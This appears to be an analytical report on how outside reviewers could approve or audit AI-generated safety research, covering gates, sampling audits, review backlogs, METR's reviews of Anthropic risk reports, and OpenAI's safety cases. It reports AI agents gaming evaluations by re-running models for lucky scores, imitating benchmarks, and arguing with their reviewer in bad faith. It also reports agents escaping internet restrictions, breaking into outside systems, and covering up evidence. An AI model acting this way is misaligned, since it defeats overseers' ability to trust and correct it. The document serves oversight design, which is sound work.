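
The freezing does part of what a registered report does, because an agent can't rewrite its hypothesis to fit the outcome. The strict rule about edits is practical here because the reviewer is a program. The evaluator enforces the approval requirement, so it doesn't depend on agents choosing to comply.

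The monitors checked only whether a method followed the rules. Chen and colleagues left the question of whether it worked to the evaluator, which had its own gate to disqualify any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On a test of instruction-following, scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten passed because, with samples of this size, the gate could not distinguish a drop from noise unless it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues state that the gate rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged, which someone who saw only the word "passed" would probably assume.

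Hard limits can also exclude work that is better in other respects. In a larger search on a model with 72 billion parameters, 12 rejected candidates had higher safety scores than the winner. All 12 had failed a limit on refusing harmless requests, and some had failed other limits too. One that failed only this limit beat the winner on nine of ten safety measures. The winner cleared the limit by 0.001, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is within measurement noise. The rejections may well have been right, since a model that refuses too much is less useful, but the winner could also have failed on a slightly different sample.

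After the runs, another monitor read the agents' complete records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each suspicious case in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Of these, 26 involved re-running an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, 10 involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and 8 involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved methods before training. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a re-run, reached the top three in its group, and none became a reported method.

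The later check counted an attempt even if the monitor had blocked it or the agent had abandoned it, so the 8 attempts can't be read as 8 failures of the gate, and the figures don't give a catch rate for the monitor. They do show that agents sometimes argue with their reviewer in bad faith, although Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The later check also had evidence that the gate lacked, because the monitors that ran before training read only the code and the paper.

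The 26 re-runs show a limit of approving code. A program can follow every rule each time it runs, but reporting only the best score is dishonest. Each winning method was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated its score. If a worthless method had a 5% chance of scoring well, 150 such methods would produce seven or eight good scores. Chen and colleagues therefore retested the leading methods on the unseen benchmark, and then in simulated conversations that played no part in the selection. An outside reviewer of a single finding would need to know how many other methods the agents had tried.

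This gate was fully automated and internal to Anthropic, which was reviewing its own agents' work. The agents, the monitor that read their code and the final judge of cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so an error that this model tends to overlook could have survived every stage. Neither the description of the monitors nor the analysis of cheating includes a figure for how often the gate wrongly refused sound work. To measure that, someone would have to check by hand whether a sample of refused methods had really broken the rules.

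### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around its internet restrictions.

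Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already called for developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, which included training, and to deploy. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

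卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

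Outside reviewers could usefully adopt the dissent report, because it gives one person the job of finding fault. The individual vetoes should stop more errors than a majority vote would, but executives who read the same documents and share the same commercial interests are not independent reviewers.

The proposal requires approval for a training run, and safety results are used only as evidence for that decision. An evaluation with a badly named test file could support the safety case, and the leaders could approve the run without anyone having examined the evaluation. In 卜's account, outside auditors get enough access to verify the argument and internal oversight bodies can read it, but only people who work for the company can stop the run.

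By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That committee comes closest to an independent check, but it does not approve each run. The company says the requirements slow its releases and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would put the company far ahead of current practice.

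### How a gate fails

No system of outside approval for AI safety results is in operation, so there are no past failures to learn from. Failures would likely come from the incentives of reviewers, who would have too much to read, and developers, who would want to get on with their work.

| Failure | What happens | Records that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Reviewers approve work they have barely examined | Planted errors they missed; which files they opened and for how long; the questions they asked |
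| Routine waivers | Exceptions become the normal way to use a result | Each waiver's reason, signatory and expiry date; waivers as a share of all uses |
| Splitting work | The developer divides a result into pieces too small to need review | A map from each decision to every result and change behind it |
| Use before approval | A team acts while the review is still open | Start times and file hashes of training jobs, compared with the approvals |

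Approval rates are a poor test for rubber-stamping. In the running example, diligent reviewers find a serious error in only 3% of the results they read, so they approve 97% if they never reject sound work. In about 30% of weeks, they would approve all 40 results they review. Four such weeks in a row would be suspicious, because diligent reviewers would have less than a 1% chance of producing them, but by then the developer would have used 160 results. Planting errors is a faster test. If each week's batch contains four planted errors, reviewers who normally catch 60% of them would miss all four less than 3% of the time.

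Vague comments are another sign. The ICLR 2025 conference ran an AI tool on more than 20,000 reviews to find vague remarks and criticisms already addressed in the paper. The tool sent private suggestions to reviewers, and 27% of those who received them revised their reviews, according to the Alignment journal. A review body could use a similar tool to detect when reports stop mentioning anything specific to the result.

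Even if each waiver is reasonable, waivers can together defeat the purpose of requiring approval. If a developer uses ten results in a month and six have waivers, reviewers have controlled only four of the ten uses, whatever their approval statistics. Counting refused waiver requests as well as granted ones would show whether the person who signs waivers ever turns one down.

Splitting is harder to see because each piece looks legitimate. A developer might break the invented training method into five small data updates, describe each as routine cleaning and submit none of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, since agents that learn that small changes go through faster may start to propose them. Reviewers can detect splitting by tracing all the data in the finished training run back to its source, instead of relying on the list of submissions.

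Software can block the most obvious use of unapproved results by refusing to start a training job that contains an unapproved file, but it can't stop a researcher from reading a pending report and planning the next experiment around it. Some of this is harmless, and forbidding it would mean hiding results from the people best placed to find mistakes in them. It becomes a problem when the team commits so much money and time to a result during the review that reviewers can no longer realistically reject it. Budget requests and planning documents may show this commitment earlier than the training logs.

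These records are useful only if the developer can't secretly edit them. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof storage of agents' activity in training, evaluation and internal use, according to 卜. A gate's approvals and waivers need the same protection, and the outside reviewers should preferably hold a copy.

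## Auditing results after they have been used

With retrospective audits, sound results can be used without waiting for review, but a flawed result can shape a training run before anyone outside the company has seen it. Reviewers then have to find the error and help determine what it affected.

### Registering results and drawing a sample

The developer first needs a register that lists every result and every use of it. The entry for the invented training method would contain the claimed reduction in deception, hashes of the code and data, the version of the agent that did the work, the number of runs it tried, and the date the large training run started using the new data. If the company later cites the finding in a safety case, that use goes into the same entry.

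To discover which findings are missing from the register, reviewers have to start from a decision and work backwards. For example, they can choose a recent training run, ask the team which findings it relied on, and look each one up. If the team names twelve findings and the register contains only nine of them, the audit could not have covered a quarter of the findings behind that run.

The reviewers draw their sample once the developer has closed the register for the period. If the developer knew beforehand which 40 of its 200 weekly results they would open, it could ask its staff to recheck only those. A random draw prevents this. It also lets reviewers estimate the register's overall error rate from the sample, which they couldn't do if they picked whatever looked suspicious. They may want to draw more heavily from results with serious consequences, and they can still estimate the overall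 rate if they know each result's chance of selection.

Since the draw could pick any result, the developer has to keep full records for all of them: the code, the data, the logs of every run and the models that the agent tested. The models are easy to forget, but if the company deletes the two small models from the invented experiment to save storage, a reviewer can't repeat the deception test. The logs need the same protection from tampering, including by the agents, as a gate's approvals and waivers. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argues that companies should treat the tools for observing them as security-critical infrastructure.

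### Examining, tracing and correcting

Reviewers examine a sampled result much as they would for prior approval, and they probably miss the same errors. But they can also see what happened after the developer used the result. If the large model deceives people as often as its predecessor did, despite the new training data, reviewers have reason to re-examine the finding.

Once the reviewers confirm a serious error, the developer lists every decision that relied on the result. For the invented method, the list includes the large training run, the internal use of the finished model, its public release and any safety case that cited the finding. It should also include later research that built on the finding. If the result was decision-critical for any of these, the developer has to make that decision again.

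Correction means withdrawing the result, telling everyone who used it and acting on the new decisions. By then the exposure window may have been open for a long time. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen a model's use for dangerous content. When the company discovered the gap, it retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Correcting an error like this requires revising old conclusions as well as fixing the faulty program.

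The reviewers should also ask why the error happened, because the same cause may have produced others. Anthropic had to search for related cases in the summer of 2026, though these were security incidents rather than errors in research results. Its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, the company noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

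Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The earlier scan had gone wrong because it covered too little, which the company discovered by preparing records for an outsider. The wider search still relied on Claude to judge transcripts of Claude, so an outside reviewer would want to read a random sample of the ones Claude cleared.

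### What a sample can reveal

Suppose a share *p* of results is seriously wrong and reviewers notice a share *d* of the serious errors they examine. If they open one result at random, the chance that it is wrong and that they notice is *pd*. The chance that they find nothing is therefore 1 − *pd*. If they open *n* results, and each is wrong or right independently of the others, the chance that they find nothing in any of them is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The chance that they find at least one serious error is

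1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

In the running example, *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.6 and *n* is 40, so the chance is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70% a week. (If exactly 10 of the 200 results are wrong every week, the chance is about 73%.) The table gives the chance for longer audits.

| Results examined | Chance of finding at least one serious error | Serious errors found, on average | Serious errors left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
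| 40, in one week | 70% | 1.2 of 10 | 8.8 |
| 80, in two weeks | 91% | 2.4 of 20 | 17.6 |
| 160, in four weeks | 99% | 4.8 of 40 | 35.2 |

After a month, the reviewers will almost certainly have found at least one flawed result, which is enough to prove that there is a problem. But they still catch only 12% of errors, and fixing the problem requires someone to examine every flawed result.

An audit can at least estimate how many flawed results remain. If the reviewers find 5 serious errors in a sample of 160 results, the observed error rate is about 3%. Dividing by a catch rate of 60% gives an actual error rate of about 5%, or 42 flawed results among the 800 that the agents produced that month. Besides the 5 already found, the developer is probably still relying on about 37 flawed results, but it doesn't know which ones. The estimate depends heavily on the catch rate. If the reviewers catch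 only 30% of errors, the month's total is closer to 83.

A week without findings is weak evidence that the results are sound. If reviewers check 40 results and find no errors, they still can't rule out an error rate as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

An audit works best on errors that share a cause. If thirty of a week's 200 results use the same badly named test file, a sample of 40 will contain about six of them. Reviewers with a 60% chance of noticing the problem in each one will catch it at least once in about 98% of such weeks. A script can then search the register for the file name and find the rest, so the audit removes all thirty. If the thirty results are wrong for thirty different reasons, the same audit removes three or four. The 98% figure assumes that each example gives reviewers an independent chance to notice the problem. If none of them would think to look at a file name, seeing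 six examples won't help.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest public record of such audits comes from METR, which published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR examined whole risk assessments, or long sections of them, rather than single results, so we can't use its reviews to estimate what share of individual findings are wrong. The reviews do show how long outside review took and how Anthropic responded.

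| METR's review | Models and their release | Anthropic's report | What METR concluded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 28 October 2025 | Sabotage risk was low | Anthropic revised its account of pressure on the models' written reasoning; METR's open issues fell from 23 to 12 |
| 12 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | February 2026, revised 3 March | Sabotage risk was very low but not negligible; several supporting claims were weak | Anthropic's revisions settled 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
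| 8 May 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | February 2026 | The section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, which METR accepted on other evidence | METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of a staff survey |
| 20 October 2026 | Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Model 2 (internal only) | 14 August 2026 | The method for assessing misalignment was questionable, but the risk was low | METR made minor edits after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions |
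| 5 November 2026 | Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Model 2 (internal only) | 14 August 2026 | Risk was low on 15 July, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Anthropic promised its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing |

In the first review, a follow-up question led Anthropic to revise parts of its own risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out on the same day as METR's review, but METR had been working on drafts since 20 August. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn not to write them down, and people who monitor its reasoning won't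 see them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had done one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies.

The March and May reviews both covered a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people at first gave answers other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that this contact might have pressured them, but it accepted that all five had then changed their answers. By May, METR had learned from Anthropic that one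 of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing response as a negative one.

The reviewers looked at one small result twice and found the counting error only the second time, after seeing more of the correspondence. The survey also supported two separate risk assessments. A register would have listed both uses under one entry, so anyone who corrected the survey would have known to check both assessments.

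METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies more serious problems than the miscount. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a 1% chance and with a 40% chance, so they can't support a claim that the risk is very low. METR also argued that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example if agents did all the engineering and analysis while people chose the direction. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

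METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had seen no sign, in its own evaluations or in months of public use, that Opus 4.6 could automate a key field of research. In March it had said that it would be less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible for an auditor to use evidence from public use, but nobody could have used that evidence to approve the model before release, and it wouldn't exist for a model the company doesn't release.

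The May review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it excluded the newer Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company first had Mythos-class models in February. So when METR published its verdict on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already had more capable models for over two months.

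The next risk report appeared on 14 August and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese news article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. In a heading, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

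METR had much better access for the last review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since the spring, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), which makes the May and November reviews hard to compare.

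By November, the July models were no longer Anthropic's newest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR partly made up for this gap with a separate assessment, published the same day, of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October.

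METR's five reviews came out between about one month and more than five months after the models' public release. Most of this time was spent working. METR finished the May review just over seven weeks after receiving the first confidential documents and published it eleven days later. Some of the work went into improving Anthropic's reports. For its March and May reviews, METR published one version on the original report and another on the revised or expected text. Of the two March versions, METR (2026) recommends the one on the original report. Without a review of the original, outsiders can't tell how many problems a developer fixed before publication.

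### Assurance levels

METR's reviews rested on very different amounts of evidence, but readers can't tell this from the conclusions alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference explicit. A level describes how much confidence an audit justifies, not how good the company's practices are, so a developer with terrible practices could undergo a very thorough audit.

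At the first level, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. Auditors at the two higher levels take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

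For research results, the levels mostly concern the register. An AAL-1 auditor can sample the register perfectly and still have to take the developer's word that it is complete. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that no second set of results exists outside it. METR did not assign a level to either of its reviews, but by this standard the October 2026 review looks like AAL-1, and the November review, with its internal data, seems closer to AAL-2.

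Some of the proposal's authors have an interest in it, because they work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that evaluate AI companies. The authors do recognise the danger of auditors depending on the companies they audit. They call for standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers, and an accredited "auditor of auditors" that could strike off bad ones.

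### Annual audits and monthly models

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but AI companies can release several models in a year. In 2026 Anthropic's releases included Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. It finished internal models even more often, about every six weeks between July and October. A company that kept up that pace would finish eight or nine between annual audits.

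In the running example, reviewers who examine 40 results a week examine 2,080 a year and find about 62 of the year's 520 serious errors. They would find the same number if they did all the work at the end of the year, but they would find them later. With weekly audits, they would find each error soon after the agents produced it, while with an annual audit they would find it after six months on average, plus the time the audit took. By then the developer might have trained several models on the result.

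Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments of whatever changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor whatever changes from day to day. They also want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops holding. METR came close to this when it stated that its May review did not apply to Mythos Preview. An annual audit could be useful for AI-generated research if it tested the review system itself, for example by checking whether the register is complete and whether the developer withdrew the results that weekly audits had found to be wrong.

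### How audits fail

Missing records can make a developer look better than it is. Suppose the records for half of the 10 flawed results have disappeared, and reviewers who draw one of those results replace it with another. They are then sampling from 195 results, of which 5 are wrong, and will on average estimate an error rate of 2.6% instead of 5%. It is safer to count a result with no records as a failure. Reviewers can spot the problem from the share of their requests that the developer can't answer. They can also compare the register with the computing logs and ask the developer to explain any large job that has no entry, such as a two-day run on hundreds of chips.

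Readers of an audit can face a similar gap even when the auditor saw everything. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is fair from a safety point of view. METR did what an auditor can in this position by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

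A sample can become predictable without any leak. If reviewers always choose the largest experiments, or the ones that a public report cites, staff will learn to take more care with those. In METR's reviews, the company wrote the argument that METR examined, although METR also asked its own questions, including more than two dozen for the March review. To test for predictability, reviewers can occasionally draw a second sample from results that the developer expects nobody to open. In the running example, reviewers should find about five serious errors in 160 results. If they find one or none in the usual sample but five in the surprise sample, the usual sample is probably cleaner than the rest, because a representative sample would have so few errors less than 5% of the time. A burst of edits to the chosen files between the draw and the handover is even stronger evidence that the usual sample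 is cleaner.

Other audits find real problems but lead to no changes. Findings then stay open and pile up, or the same one appears in audit after audit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed that summer's break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It may well have been working on them, but describing them was not enough to prevent the incidents.

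The early warning threshold may be another case. Days after METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed it, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the company's threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that no one could be confident in that decision, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9. But METR had called the crossing only "plausible", and thezvi notes that METR's estimate concerned a newer model than the one Anthropic released, so Anthropic could reasonably disagree. The case matters for audit design because nothing obliged Anthropic to change its decision or even to answer METR.

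Auditors who need the developer's goodwill may also soften what they report. Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's reviews in March, May and October 2026, though it never did. It also let METR say publicly throughout the March and May reviews that they were under way. In METR's pilot assessment of four companies earlier that year, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

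Developers and reviewers can agree before the first audit on what happens when reviewers confirm a serious error. For example, the developer might have 14 days to withdraw the result or explain in writing why it will keep using it. After that, no new training run could use the result until the reviewers had closed the finding. Reviewers could judge whether the audit was having any effect by tracking how many days the developer took to withdraw results and how many decisions it reopened. If reviewers confirm five serious errors in a month and the developer reopens no decisions, either none of the errors affected a decision that mattered or nobody checked which decisions relied on them.

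## What gets through when review falls behind

In the running example, outside reviewers examine 40 of the 200 results each week. A strict gate keeps the other 160 waiting, while default approval and a retrospective audit let the developer use them without outside review.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose agents submit λ results a week and reviewers examine μ. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog at a strict gate grows by λ − μ every week. After *t* weeks it contains (λ − μ)*t* results, and a new one has to wait

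(λ − μ)*t* / μ weeks

while reviewers work through everything ahead of it. An audit has no backlog, but its coverage falls to μ/λ.

In the example, the backlog grows by 160 results a week. After ten weeks, 1,600 results are waiting and a new one will wait 40 weeks. Each further week adds another four weeks, so after a year the wait is about four years. Even if the review body expanded at week ten to examine 240 results a week, it would need another 40 weeks to clear the backlog. The audit covers 20% of results throughout.

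Waits can be long even when reviewers have slightly more capacity than work, because results don't arrive evenly and some take longer to review than others. Reviewers who have nothing to do on a quiet Monday can't save those hours for a busy Thursday. Foster, Hosking and Ziya (2010), in *A Spoonful of Math Helps the Medicine Go Down*, explain the simplest model of this, which has random arrivals, random review times and one reviewer (or one team that takes one result at a time). The average number of results waiting or under review is

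ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ = λ/μ.

Dividing that number by λ gives the average time from submission to verdict. The table applies the formula to a team that can examine 40 results a week.

| Results submitted per week | Share of capacity in use | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 | A quarter of a working day |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 1.25 working days |
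| 38 | 95% | 19 | 2.5 working days |
| 39 | 97.5% | 39 | 5 working days |
| 40 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 36 submissions to 39 adds 8% to the workload but quadruples the time to a verdict. Real reviews would take longer, since several people would work in parallel and each might need days, but the time would still rise sharply near full capacity.

Foster and colleagues also give the example of a hypothetical drug treatment clinic with 32 beds, where one patient arrives per day on average and each stays 28 days. Patients occupy 28 beds on average, so an eighth of the beds are spare. The clinic is still full on about a third of days, and patients who have to wait for a bed wait 4.1 days on average.

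AI-generated research may arrive less evenly than patients do. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the number of methods that agents produced for a single problem ranged from 44 to 221. According to a standard approximation called Kingman's formula, the average wait is roughly proportional to

(*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²) / 2,

where *c*ₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and *c*ₛ is the same ratio for review times. Both are 1 in the simple model. If agents submitted in bursts that raised *c*ₐ² to 5, the average wait would triple with no change in the number of results. A single burst can also do lasting damage. At 36 submissions a week, the reviewers have room for only 4 extra, so an unexpected batch of 100 results would take them 25 weeks to clear.

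### How many flawed results each rule lets through

The next table compares the rules for one week of the running example, assuming that reviewers pick results at random and never refuse sound work.

| Rule | Results the developer may use | Seriously flawed results among them | Errors caught | Results marked "approved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 10 | None | None |
| Strict gate | About 39 | 0.8 | 1.2, before use | About 39 |
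| Gate with default approval | About 199 | 8.8 | 1.2, before use | About 199 |
| Random audit | 200 | 10 at first, 8.8 after the audit | 1.2, after use | None |

A strict gate lets through by far the fewest flawed results, mainly because it lets through few results of any kind. Of the 1,600 results in the queue after ten weeks, about 80 are seriously wrong and 1,520 are sound. Holding them all back makes sense only if acting on a flawed result does, on average, more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That could easily be true of a finding that supports a decision to release a dangerous model, but it is probably false for a small improvement to a test the company already runs. Sorting results by consequence could allow a different rule for each.

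A long wait also makes sound results less useful. Anthropic has recently had a new internal model about every six weeks, so after a 40-week wait for review, a finding about the current model would be six or seven models behind.

Default approval removes this problem but lets in 8.8 flawed results a week, as many as a random audit leaves undetected. Its one advantage over the audit is that the developer never uses the 1.2 flawed results that reviewers catch.

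Default approval can also delay results without helping reviewers catch more errors. Suppose the deadline is two weeks and reviewers take results in the order they arrive. Within three weeks, the queue is so long that reviewers only reach results just before their deadline. From then on, every result waits almost two weeks, and four out of five are approved unread. If reviewers instead drew 40 results at random on the day of submission and released the other 160 at once, they would catch just as many errors, and most results would have no wait. This would effectively be an audit, except that the developer couldn't use the sampled results until reviewers had finished.

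The bigger difference is that an audit register shows that nobody examined the other 160, whereas default approval gives them the same status as results that a reviewer read carefully. Someone who builds a safety case on ten approved findings may assume that a reviewer examined each one, in which case the chance of at least one serious error would be about 19%. If the ten came through an overloaded gate with default approval, the chance is about 36%, compared with 40% with no review. The developer could become much more confident in evidence that is barely better. At a minimum, the record should use different words for "a reviewer approved this" and "the deadline passed".

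### Reviewing everything in a fifth of the time

Reviewers who fall behind may speed up. If they spend a fifth of the usual time on each result, they can look at all 200. With a catch rate of *c*, they find 10*c* serious errors a week, compared with 1.2 when they examine 40 results properly. Faster review therefore finds more serious errors as long as its catch rate stays above 12%.

This may be easier than it sounds. Radiologists have had to read more and more images per shift, and *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25%. If every doubling raised the share of missed errors by that much, reviewers who normally miss 40% would miss about 67% when working five times as fast. They would still catch a third of the errors, or about 3.3 a week.

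However, a single estimate from radiology is weak evidence here, and the effect of faster review depends on the task. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a paper on how fast radiologists should report one type of scan, notes that quick reading reduces accuracy only slightly on simple X-rays but commonly does harm on complex studies with many images. A research result with code, data and logs is more like the complex study. Some checks also can't be sped up. If a full review takes a working day, a reviewer with a fifth of that time has about an hour and a half, which may not be enough to rerun an experiment. The people in Shenoy and colleagues' study had about that long per record and did badly, although deliberate sabotage is probably harder to notice than an honest mistake.

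A quick look at every result could work well for finding obvious errors, but it is a poor basis for approval. Even with a catch rate of one third, 3.4% of the approved results would be seriously wrong, compared with 2.1% after a full review and 5% with no review. At the break-even catch rate of 12%, the reviewers would do no better than default approval, and they would have endorsed 199 results instead of 39.

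### What happened when software teams produced more code

We don't have measurements of outside reviewers struggling with AI safety research. The closest evidence comes from software development, where programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

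| Measure | Change over the study |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times the level of early 2025 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1.5 times |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times |
| Share with any human review | 89% to 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% to 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% to 21% |

The last row is the most useful one for a review body. The number of pull requests roughly tripled and the share with a written human comment roughly halved, so the number of commented reviews grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. Careful attention per person therefore hardly changed, which fits the fixed capacity assumed in the queue arithmetic.

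The company's overall speed could have hidden the delays in human review. The time within which 90% of all pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that reviewers did not get faster and that the company kept pace by having work bypass careful human review.

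The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same author. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code. An approval without comment can also be correct, since many changes are fine. Errors in safety research are less likely to be discovered, so these measures would be even less reassuring there.

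Public AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues compared code review in early 2024 with late 2025 to mid-2026 in more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Those other changes probably include plenty of AI-written code too, because Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests and treat that as a minimum.

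Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in comments per line gives a roughly flat or slightly higher number of comments per contributor. This is only a rough check because it mixes medians with pooled averages, but it suggests, as the company's data do, that people wrote about as many comments as before and spread them over far more code. Some of the decline in comments per line may be harmless, since AI tools may write longer code for the same task and automated reviewers may now make the simple comments that people used to make.

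The share of pull requests that people reviewed did not reliably reflect this change. Among pull requests without detected AI use, it stayed near 80% throughout, even as comments per line halved. It did fall for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, which used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end. The drop was smaller, to about 40%, among repositories that were active throughout.

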